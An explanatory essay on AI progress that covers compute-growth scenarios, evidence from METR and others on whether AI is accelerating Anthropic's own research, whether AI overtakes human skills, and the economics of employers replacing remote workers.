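Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and then doubles each year. If the price of compute keeps falling by 30% a year, spending on the largest run would grow by 40% a year after 2030. The largest run in 2035 would cost about $660 billion, compared with $21 trillion if fourfold growth continued, and would use one thirty-second as much compute.

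The effect on AI's abilities depends on how much of the progress comes from compute growth. Call that share s, let T be the current doubling time for task length, and suppose other sources of progress continue as before. Then

new doubling time = T / (1 − s/2)

With a current doubling time of four months, the next five years would look like this:

| Share of progress from compute growth | Doubling time after 2030 | Growth in task length, 2030–2035 |
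|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 33,000× |
| Half | 5.3 months | 2,400× |
| All | 8 months | 180× |

Nobody knows how much compute growth contributes to AI progress as a whole, though METR found that it didn't cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The growth figures also assume that the trend in task length will continue for nine more years, which is far beyond the evidence.

The slowdown would delay only abilities that AI would otherwise gain after 2030. An ability expected in 2034 on the old trend would arrive in 2035 if half of progress came from compute growth, and in 2038 if all of it did. The later date becomes more likely if a chip shortage also slows the search for better algorithms. Forecasting AI Futures notes that, according to Anthropic, promising ideas need testing at scale, and those tests would need the same scarce chips.

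## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and the company's use of AI in its own research was probably the main reason. METR published both conclusions on November 5, 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The evidence is stronger for the faster pace than for its cause.

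### The research feedback loop

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run an experiment, study the results and build whatever works into the next model. A model that programs well can help with most of these steps. If it makes the work faster, a better model arrives sooner, and that model helps even more with the one after it. Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

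So far, AI research still depends on people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, on Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's measured AI research and development (R&D) work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. If AI ever did the research without people, progress could become much faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

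### Faster researchers, the same chips

Suppose testing an idea takes four days of a researcher's work and three days of computing. If AI doubles the researcher's speed, the test takes five days instead of seven, so research goes 1.4 times as fast. If AI made the researcher's work instant, the test would still take three days of computing, so research would go only 2.3 times as fast.

Real companies have more room to adapt. Researchers with time to spare can design cheaper experiments or catch a bug before it wastes a long run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore uses a formula with no fixed ceiling:

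pace of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times as fast the staff work, and C is how many times as much compute they have for experiments. If L doubles and C stays the same, research goes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to research, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. So the overall pace is

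2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3 = 1.31

Making researchers twice as productive therefore speeds up progress by about 31%. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The choice makes a large difference when the speed-up is large:

| Researchers' speed | Progress, labour exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.15× | 1.31× | 1.42× |
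| 4× | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
| 12× | 1.74× | 2.95× | 4.13× |

With the middle exponent, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

Under the formula's demanding definition of speed, staff who are four times as fast do everything in a quarter of the time, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. AI could also finish last week's work four times as fast without making staff four times as fast in this sense, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped, and much of that work is worth less.

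### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Asking researchers is the simplest way to estimate their speed, but METR found in early 2025 that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI helped them. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers estimated each task's duration before they knew whether they could use AI, which gave METR a fair baseline.

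Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% more productive. They overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.4. With an error that large, developers working 1.4 times as fast would report that their speed had doubled.

Developers may have lost some of the time repairing the AI's unfinished code. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers may remember how quickly the code appeared and forget the time they spent repairing it. The trial covered only early-2025 tools and developers working on code they already knew.

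METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

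Both later intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because some developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

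Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, two of them take one hour each and the other eight take nine. AI saves 26% of the time overall, but the measured saving is only 10% if the developer keeps the two tasks it helps with most out of the study. METR therefore thinks its later figures probably understate the benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

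In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so both results could be right, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt the survey.

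Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In March 2026, the median employee claimed a fourfold increase in output. By October, staff using the company's best internal model put the increase at about twelvefold, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The October figure came largely from informal Slack polls. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey, including its small sample and how it framed its questions.

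Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the fourfold figure literally either. It estimated that AI would have to help about ten times as much to double the overall pace of progress. Taken literally, that would mean staff working 40 times as fast, which by Redwood Research's formula would make progress more than five times as fast. Redwood Research guessed in the spring that Anthropic's staff worked about 1.55 times as fast with AI.

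### From lines of code to research

Counting what people produce avoids relying on their impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The paper adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much faster research would go as a result, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then raises a researcher's total output by

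8^0.5 = 2.8 times

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 3.1 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other kinds of work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their day coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. They can use the time they save for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day and need to be only about four times as fast.

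The quality of the code matters more, because AI probably helps most with the least important code, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand. Kwa allowed for this and estimated that AI multiplied researchers' output by about 2.5. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, which METR's first trial weakly suggests, the estimate falls to about 2. Under Redwood Research's formula, multiplying output by 2.5 makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. So even if researchers' output had more than doubled by the spring of 2026, the pace of progress may not have doubled.

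### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* started instead with how quickly the models were improving. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied the company's data on training, compute, staffing and code, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They also saw the benchmark scores of models Anthropic hadn't released.

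METR estimates that since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's combined capabilities index, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October. Their scores also make the estimate less dependent on Claude Mythos Preview, which dominated the estimates from the spring.

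Drawing on the other evidence too, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the project agreed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who began as sceptics are less likely to have read a doubling into ambiguous data.

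The company had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). METR reviewed a private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

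### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, with a lot of uncertainty, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI's share alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast as before.

By Redwood Research's formula, that would require AI to make researchers about 4.2 times as fast, or 3.1 times if labour matters more than the formula assumes. Both figures lie between Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring and the twelvefold gain in October's staff polls. METR's guess is plausible because Anthropic's internal models improved over the summer, but the other estimates don't confirm it.

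Reasoning models could instead explain the faster progress. Epoch AI found that, after an initial jump, they improve about two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about a year into METR's baseline period. If progress became 2.5 times as fast at that point and stayed that fast, the rate after October 2025 would be about 1.5 times the baseline average, even if AI gave researchers no help.

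This could explain more than half of the measured increase, though 1.5 is probably too high. The initial jump would have raised scores during the baseline period, narrowing the difference. Epoch AI also studied models from many companies, while METR saw how Anthropic developed its models. But the example shows that benchmark scores alone can't establish the 80% figure, which depends on evidence outsiders haven't seen.

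Most of that evidence is missing from the published report. Anthropic could redact any confidential information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

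### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI reported in September that its agents' success rates on research tasks of several lengths had generally risen between January and July.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves a researcher. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, the average falls from three hours to two and three quarters, a saving of 15 minutes. If it succeeds half the time, the average falls to two hours, which saves an hour, four times as much.

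Use of agents has grown along with their success. Before June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than people did. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But hours worked are a poor measure of useful output, because an agent can spend all night on a failed approach. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

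OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and expects that work to become the main limit on progress. It also names compute as a limit. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had far more chips than in 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI hasn't published an overall rate of progress to compare with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, but its figures show that a second leading company is getting much more research work out of its models.

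### Will the faster pace last?

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of these limits changed several times as it saw more data. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

The loop keeps accelerating only if better tools speed up research by more than the problems get harder. Suppose each year's worth of progress makes research 30% faster but makes the next year's worth 20% harder to achieve. The next step then takes 1.2/1.3 = 0.92 years, the one after it 0.85 years, and so on. In theory, an unlimited number of steps would fit into 13 years, though physical limits would intervene long before that. If each step instead makes the next one 40% harder, the steps take 1.08 years, then 1.16, and progress slows even though the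 tools keep improving.

METR considers further acceleration a significant risk because it saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. Claude's growing share of the research also suggests further acceleration. Most of the help METR saw came from AI assisting people, so AI could help more if agents learn to work alone. Growth in compute also speeds up research. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by Redwood Research's formula makes research 3^0.45 = 1.6 times as fast even with no improvement in labour.

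There are several reasons to doubt that AI is already speeding up its own improvement. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. If the gains in late 2025 owed a lot to causes other than AI, some of them could have come from changes the company can make only once. People also still make the most important contributions to training, and as agents take over the routine work, further improvements in coding save less of the remaining time.

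The pace therefore seems more likely to stay above its old level than to keep accelerating, because the company would keep its tools even if they stopped improving. Progress that would take five years at the pace before October 2025 would take two and a half at a steady doubled pace, or about a year and a half if the pace also doubled again every year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, but one year of faster progress at one company can't show which of these paths AI is on.

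## Does AI overtake people because human skills stay fixed?

AI can overtake people even while their skills improve, as long as it improves faster for long enough. If human skills never change, AI progress could still level off before it catches up. Even so, the claim that AI will eventually do everything people do commonly starts from the assumption that human skills stay fixed.

### The argument in four steps

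At its simplest, the argument runs:

1. AI's ability keeps rising.
2. Human ability barely changes.
3. The same tasks can measure both.
4. AI therefore passes people on one task after another, and eventually on all of them.

In an opinion essay, the futurist Jamie Metzl comes close to saying that AI overtakes people because human skills stay fixed. He writes that if people stay where they are while AI keeps getting better, it will exceed their abilities "in an ever-growing number of domains". He concludes that people have to improve too, so he doesn't regard their skills as permanently fixed.

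In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) contrast AI's rapid gains with "a human baseline that does not improve at all". They limit this claim to well-specified tasks that are easy to evaluate, and think people keep advantages in long projects and unfamiliar problems.

Amodei makes the boldest version of this claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if its exponential progress continues. His argument depends more on AI's breadth than on human skills staying fixed. Farm machinery replaced a few human abilities, and people could still use others in factories and offices, but he expects AI to match nearly everything the human mind can do.

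### When the lines cross

Suppose people score 20 points higher than AI on some test. If AI gains a points a year and people gain h, AI catches up after

years = 20 / (a − h)

| AI's gain per year | People's gain per year | AI catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 2 years |
| 10 points | 4 points | 3.3 years |
| 10 points | 8 points | 10 years |
| 10 points | 10 points | Never |

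The July revision of the occupational study by Mertens and colleagues, which now draws on more than 60,000 evaluations, provides a measured rate for AI's side of the formula. Success rates on text-based tasks rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. That pace would close a 20-point gap in 2 to 2.5 years if human skills stayed fixed.

A straight-line projection of success rates works less well as they approach 100%. Mertens and colleagues also found that failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At one halving every 2.5 years, AI needs 1.8 years to go from 50% success to 70%, but four years to go from 70% to 90%, because the second gain requires eliminating two thirds of the remaining failures.

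People's skills also differ, so AI doesn't overtake everyone at the same time. Across the 41 models in the study, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's. An AI could therefore match a mediocre employee years before it matched a good one.

Nobody has a comparable rate for people, partly because researchers seldom test them twice. In 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier, and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the experts within about a year. But human scores like this one stay fixed because nobody repeats the test, even if the experts have since learned more or gained better tools.

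METR's time horizons show roughly how much faster people would have to get to keep up with AI. Suppose new tools let people do every task in half the time METR recorded. A two-hour task would become a one-hour task, and every model's horizon would be half as long. If horizons double every four months, AI would make up the difference in four months. To stay ahead indefinitely, people would have to double their speed every four months.

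People do improve, sometimes with a machine's help. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied chess computers, which reached Western players from 1977 but were almost unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the study covered more than 20,000 players and half a million games, and found that players with access to the computers learned faster. But computers improved much more than human players did, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

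For people working alone, the evidence therefore fits the rows of the table where they gain little or nothing. It is less informative about tasks where AI is improving slowly, such as remembering what matters over months in a job.

### A person with AI as the rival

People who use AI benefit when the model improves. If they could always score five points higher than AI alone, they would improve as fast as AI does, and it would never overtake them. Whether AI overtakes them depends on whether they can keep that lead.

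*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two measures that people often confuse. If P is performance, then

augmentation = P(person with AI) − P(person)

synergy = P(person with AI) − the higher of P(person) and P(AI)

Augmentation and synergy can differ widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a randomized trial of medical diagnosis in which doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Augmentation, the gain over doctors alone, was two points, too small to distinguish from chance. Synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 16 points. The doctors would have scored much higher by copying the model's answers, though the trial used written cases rather than real patients.

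That trial is an extreme case, but synergy seems to be uncommon. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did not beat the better of the two working alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, and their results varied widely. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a later tournament in which people and models predicted how new ventures would do. Adding the best human expert's predictions to the best model's did not improve on the model alone. The test only combined finished predictions, so it can't rule out gains from people and models working together.

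A simple model of checking shows why help can turn into harm. Suppose AI gives the right answer with probability p. A reviewer fixes a share c of its wrong answers and mistakenly changes a share w of its right ones. Reviewing raises accuracy only if

c × (1 − p) > w × p, or p < c / (c + w)

A reviewer who fixes half of the errors and spoils 3% of the right answers improves the output of any AI that is less than 94% accurate. With the same skill, they would raise accuracy from 80% to about 88%, but lower it from 98% to 96%.

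How long a reviewer stays useful also depends on whether they know anything the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that as a person's knowledge overlaps more with the AI's, the range of AI ability over which the two together beat either one alone gets narrower. In the checking model, a reviewer who knows much the same things as the AI might fix only a tenth of its errors, and would then start doing harm once the AI was 77% accurate. The accountant who remembers which supplier bills twice could stay useful for longer, until somebody gives the AI the same information.

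In chess, the human skills that mattered changed as engines improved. In the early years of "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help, engines did the calculation and people supplied the strategy. Kasparov later wrote that a good method for working with several engines could make up for weaker chess skill. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, ordinary chess skill became a worse predictor of results in these games as engines grew stronger, and skill at choosing and tuning engines began to matter. When an engine is far better at choosing moves, a person who overrules it is much more likely to do harm than good.

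People have more to contribute to office work than to chess, since somebody has to decide what the work is for. But the job of deciding what a machine should do may not need many people. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, one person can finish ten times as much by doing the other 10%. Employment in that job will then fall unless customers want ten times as much of the work, or a hundred times as much if AI does 99%. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has cited both sides of this: the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases demand, and Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits its speed.

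### New tasks, and whether they run out

People displaced from one task have historically moved to others, including new ones. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this in 2018 as a race between automation and the creation of new tasks at which people have the advantage. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, people can keep their share of the work even if machines keep improving.

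Amodei replies that AI will be good at the new tasks too. He adds that developers measure each model's weaknesses and train the next one on them, so gaps that people might have filled often close within months. This argument is convincing for weaknesses that developers can easily test, but less convincing for judgement, where METR's tests found weaker results and grading is expensive.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, answer Acemoglu and Restrepo differently. They break work down into very small mental operations and argue that new jobs only recombine them. Writing prompts for AI was a new task, for example, but people were deciding what they wanted, writing requests, reading the results and judging whether to try again long before language models existed. If machines can do every small operation, new jobs won't include anything that only people can do.

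Their model ranks these operations by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs. A rising threshold marks the most complex operation that machines can do. What happens next depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity:

- If it does, the threshold eventually passes it and machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh's reason for thinking so is that the human brain has finite computing power.
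- If it doesn't, some work always remains for people. Wages can rise forever if enough of the work is very complex, but eventually collapse if too little is.

The best available reason to go from "each task" to "all tasks" is that the human brain is finite. A machine could therefore in principle do any mental work a person can, but today's training methods may not produce such a machine, because a model also needs suitable data and feedback.

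Wages in this model can fall well before machines can do everything. Suppose the economy has one worker and K units of capital, and machines can do a share s of the tasks. If the tasks depend on each other fairly strongly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), then

output = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²)

wage = (output × (1 − s))²

These formulas hold until s reaches K/(K + 1). Beyond that point there is more than enough capital for the automated tasks and too little work left that only people can do, so the worker earns no more than a unit of capital. With nine units of capital, the results are:

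| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The worker gains from automation at first, because the machines' output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Past about 70% automation, the loss of tasks outweighs that gain and the wage falls. More capital delays the fall. With 99 units of capital, the wage at 90% automation would be 30 instead of 1, though it would still drop to 1 at full automation.

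One of Korinek and Suh's scenarios resembles a rapid takeover of remote work. AI automates a large batch of cognitive jobs but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again. People could therefore go through a long period of low pay even if they eventually have plenty of work.

### Comparative advantage has a price

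An AI that is better than people at everything still can't do everything at once if chips are scarce. By the principle of comparative advantage, both sides gain when each does the work that requires it to give up the least other work.

Suppose an AI can do 60 bank reconciliations or write 20 client letters in an hour, while an accountant can do only one reconciliation or write one letter. In the time it takes to write a letter, the AI could do three reconciliations, but the accountant could do only one. The firm therefore does best if the accountant writes letters. Each hour the accountant spends writing frees three minutes of the AI's time, enough for three reconciliations.

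The firm won't pay the accountant more than those three minutes cost, however. In general,

highest hourly wage = price of an AI hour / AI's speed relative to the person

where the relative speed is for the person's best task. Here the AI is 20 times as fast at letters, so the maximum wage depends on what an hour of its time costs:

| Price of an AI hour | Highest wage for the accountant |
|---|---|
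| $1,000 | $50 an hour |
| $100 | $5 an hour |
| $10 | 50 cents an hour |

Comparative advantage therefore gives people reason to expect work at some wage, but not at their present wage or even one they could live on. A shortage of chips would protect wages by making AI expensive to use. Cheaper chips and more efficient models would lower wages, even if AI got no better at the work.

People may also pay for some work because a human does it. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Few remote jobs are obvious candidates, since clients often never meet the person who does the work.

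### Skills that fade with disuse

Human ability could also fall if people stop practising. In the simple model, a loss of two points a year would let AI overtake people only slightly sooner, after 1.7 years instead of 2. The loss matters more for checking work, because a reviewer who catches fewer errors stops being useful sooner.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In a 2025 Polish study, hospitals introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Experienced doctors then found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Margondai and colleagues caution that the study followed only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas per procedure didn't fall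 significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
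|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients where needed, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But the trial was too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning their job, and any improvement from that could have hidden some harm from relying on AI.

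AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. Similarly, two reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills.

Aviation is a more worrying comparison for office work. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Supervising an AI agent requires those last two skills. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelance translators and programmers are already moving from producing work to checking AI's work, and risk losing skills as a result. Employees have some access to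 retraining, which freelancers commonly lack. The medical evidence is too mixed to show that skill loss is widespread, but employers who plan to rely on people to check AI's work have reason to keep them in practice.

### What expertise is still worth

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that experts get more out of AI than beginners do, which suggests that AI has not yet made human skill irrelevant. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated each user's expertise at the task, so an accountant who couldn't program but knew exactly which reconciliation rules a program had to enforce counted as an expert.

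Novices achieved success verifiable from the transcript, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

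Two of the comparisons are less reassuring for specialists. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and deep expertise added little more. Professional training in software also mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, so a lawyer or manager who understood the problem could do nearly as well as a programmer.

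The study can't show that expertise caused the success. Anthropic compared similar kinds of tasks, but a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. Experts may leave clearer signs that they got what they wanted. Anthropic notes that if the benefits of expertise shrink over time, models are probably starting to supply the judgement that users now provide. The data end in April 2026, so they don't cover the several generations of stronger models that followed.

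Expertise already seems to matter less on the freelance market. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They used each freelancer's credentials, reputation, self-description and price to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win, then estimated how much each factor contributed to the prediction. They compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in fields with more and less exposure to AI.

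| Part of the profile | Change in the most exposed field, relative to an unexposed one |
|---|---|
| Self-description | −2.8% |
| Credentials | −2.4% |
| Reputation | −2.9% |
| Price | +1.1% |

Together, the three signals of skill contributed 7.8% less to predicted demand, and the drop reached 10.1% in the last year of data. Part of the drop follows from the method, because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand. Demand for freelancers in the most exposed field fell by about 7%, so the total had to fall too. The rise in the importance of price is more informative because it happened despite that decline. Cheaper freelancers in the most exposed fields won 7.9% more contracts by the end of the period, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Siddiq and Zhang can't fully separate a change in what clients value from a change in the jobs they post. The study also used profiles from March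 2026 for the whole period.

The two studies are compatible. If a competent person with AI does nearly as well as an expert with AI, clients have less reason to pay for the expert, even though both still do much better than a novice. Human skill can therefore lose much of its market value before AI can do the work alone.

### The version that survives

AI can overtake people even while human skills improve. The argument is strongest when it compares how fast AI and people improve at a particular task. If AI keeps improving faster than people and doesn't level off below them, it will overtake people working alone. It will later overtake people working with AI, when their corrections start to do more harm than good.

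If the trend continues, AI could overtake people within only a few years on text-based tasks with clear instructions, where it gains 8 to 10 points a year. To overtake them in all remote work, AI would also have to keep improving on the tasks where its progress is slowest, including those that depend on judgement, memory and unwritten knowledge. The human brain's finite capacity suggests that AI can eventually master these tasks, but it doesn't indicate when.

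## Would employers replace remote workers as soon as AI could do the work?

Employers would probably not replace remote workers all at once. They have the most reason to start where the work comes in small, separate jobs and mistakes do little harm. Elsewhere they are more likely to hire fewer people while they work out how to use the AI. The 2026 labour data fit this pattern, with falling demand for small freelance jobs and somewhat fewer job advertisements, but no mass replacement of remote employees.

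OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* treats AI's ability to do the work as only one of four things that shape a job's future. The others are whether the job still needs a person, how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper, and how much people actually use AI for it.

### The price of a twenty-step job

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a twenty-step job without a mistake 36% of the time, as calculated in the first section. At 99% per step, the figure is 82% (0.99^20). Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% therefore more than doubles the number of jobs finished without a mistake.

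The first section's accountant needs an hour for the job, which costs the employer $40. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average agent request on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models, used 48,282 tokens between June and October 2026. If each of the job's twenty steps takes one such request, the job uses about 970,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. Most of an agent's tokens are input, the material it reads. If input makes up 95% of the tokens and costs a fifth as much per token as output, the job costs about $9.

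Suppose too that the accountant spends 15 minutes checking the result, catches every failure and redoes failed jobs by hand:

| Success per step | Whole job right | Agent | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | $9 | $10 | $26 | $45 |
| 99% | 82% | $9 | $10 | $7 | $26 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $9 | $10 | $1 | $20 |

The agent costs less than a quarter of the accountant's wage in every row, but the firm loses money by using it at 95% reliability per step and breaks even at just over 96%. Small gains in reliability around that point could therefore make many employers switch within a short time, even if the models improved smoothly.

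At 99.9%, checking is half of the total cost, and the employer can save much more only by checking less. If the accountant would catch nine failures in ten, stopping the checks saves money only when an uncaught mistake costs less than about $600 on average. A wrong caption on a marketing picture probably costs less than that, but a wrong tax return may cost far more.

Checking AI's work takes up a lot of staff time at firms that already use agents. Jo Drake, technology chief at the British company THG Ingenuity, is redesigning junior jobs around managing and checking that work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo neumí s AI, má smůlu*. She thinks this is a good way for beginners to learn because there is so much to check.

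### Access, liability and customers

An agent can reconcile a bank account if it can read the statement and post entries in the books. To take over the accountant's whole job, it would also need to pay suppliers, write to them and open the payroll files. Each permission makes the agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful. A cautious firm will start with read-only access, so a person will still have to do the rest of the job.

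Someone also has to be accountable for the work. An accountant who pays the wrong supplier can lose their job or licence. An AI agent has neither to lose, so the firm bears the loss unless its contract with the AI company says otherwise. Tawil expects human checking to matter most in law, medicine and financial transactions. These fields also offer some of the largest savings, since top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Firms in these fields therefore have reason both to use AI and to keep a person who approves its work.

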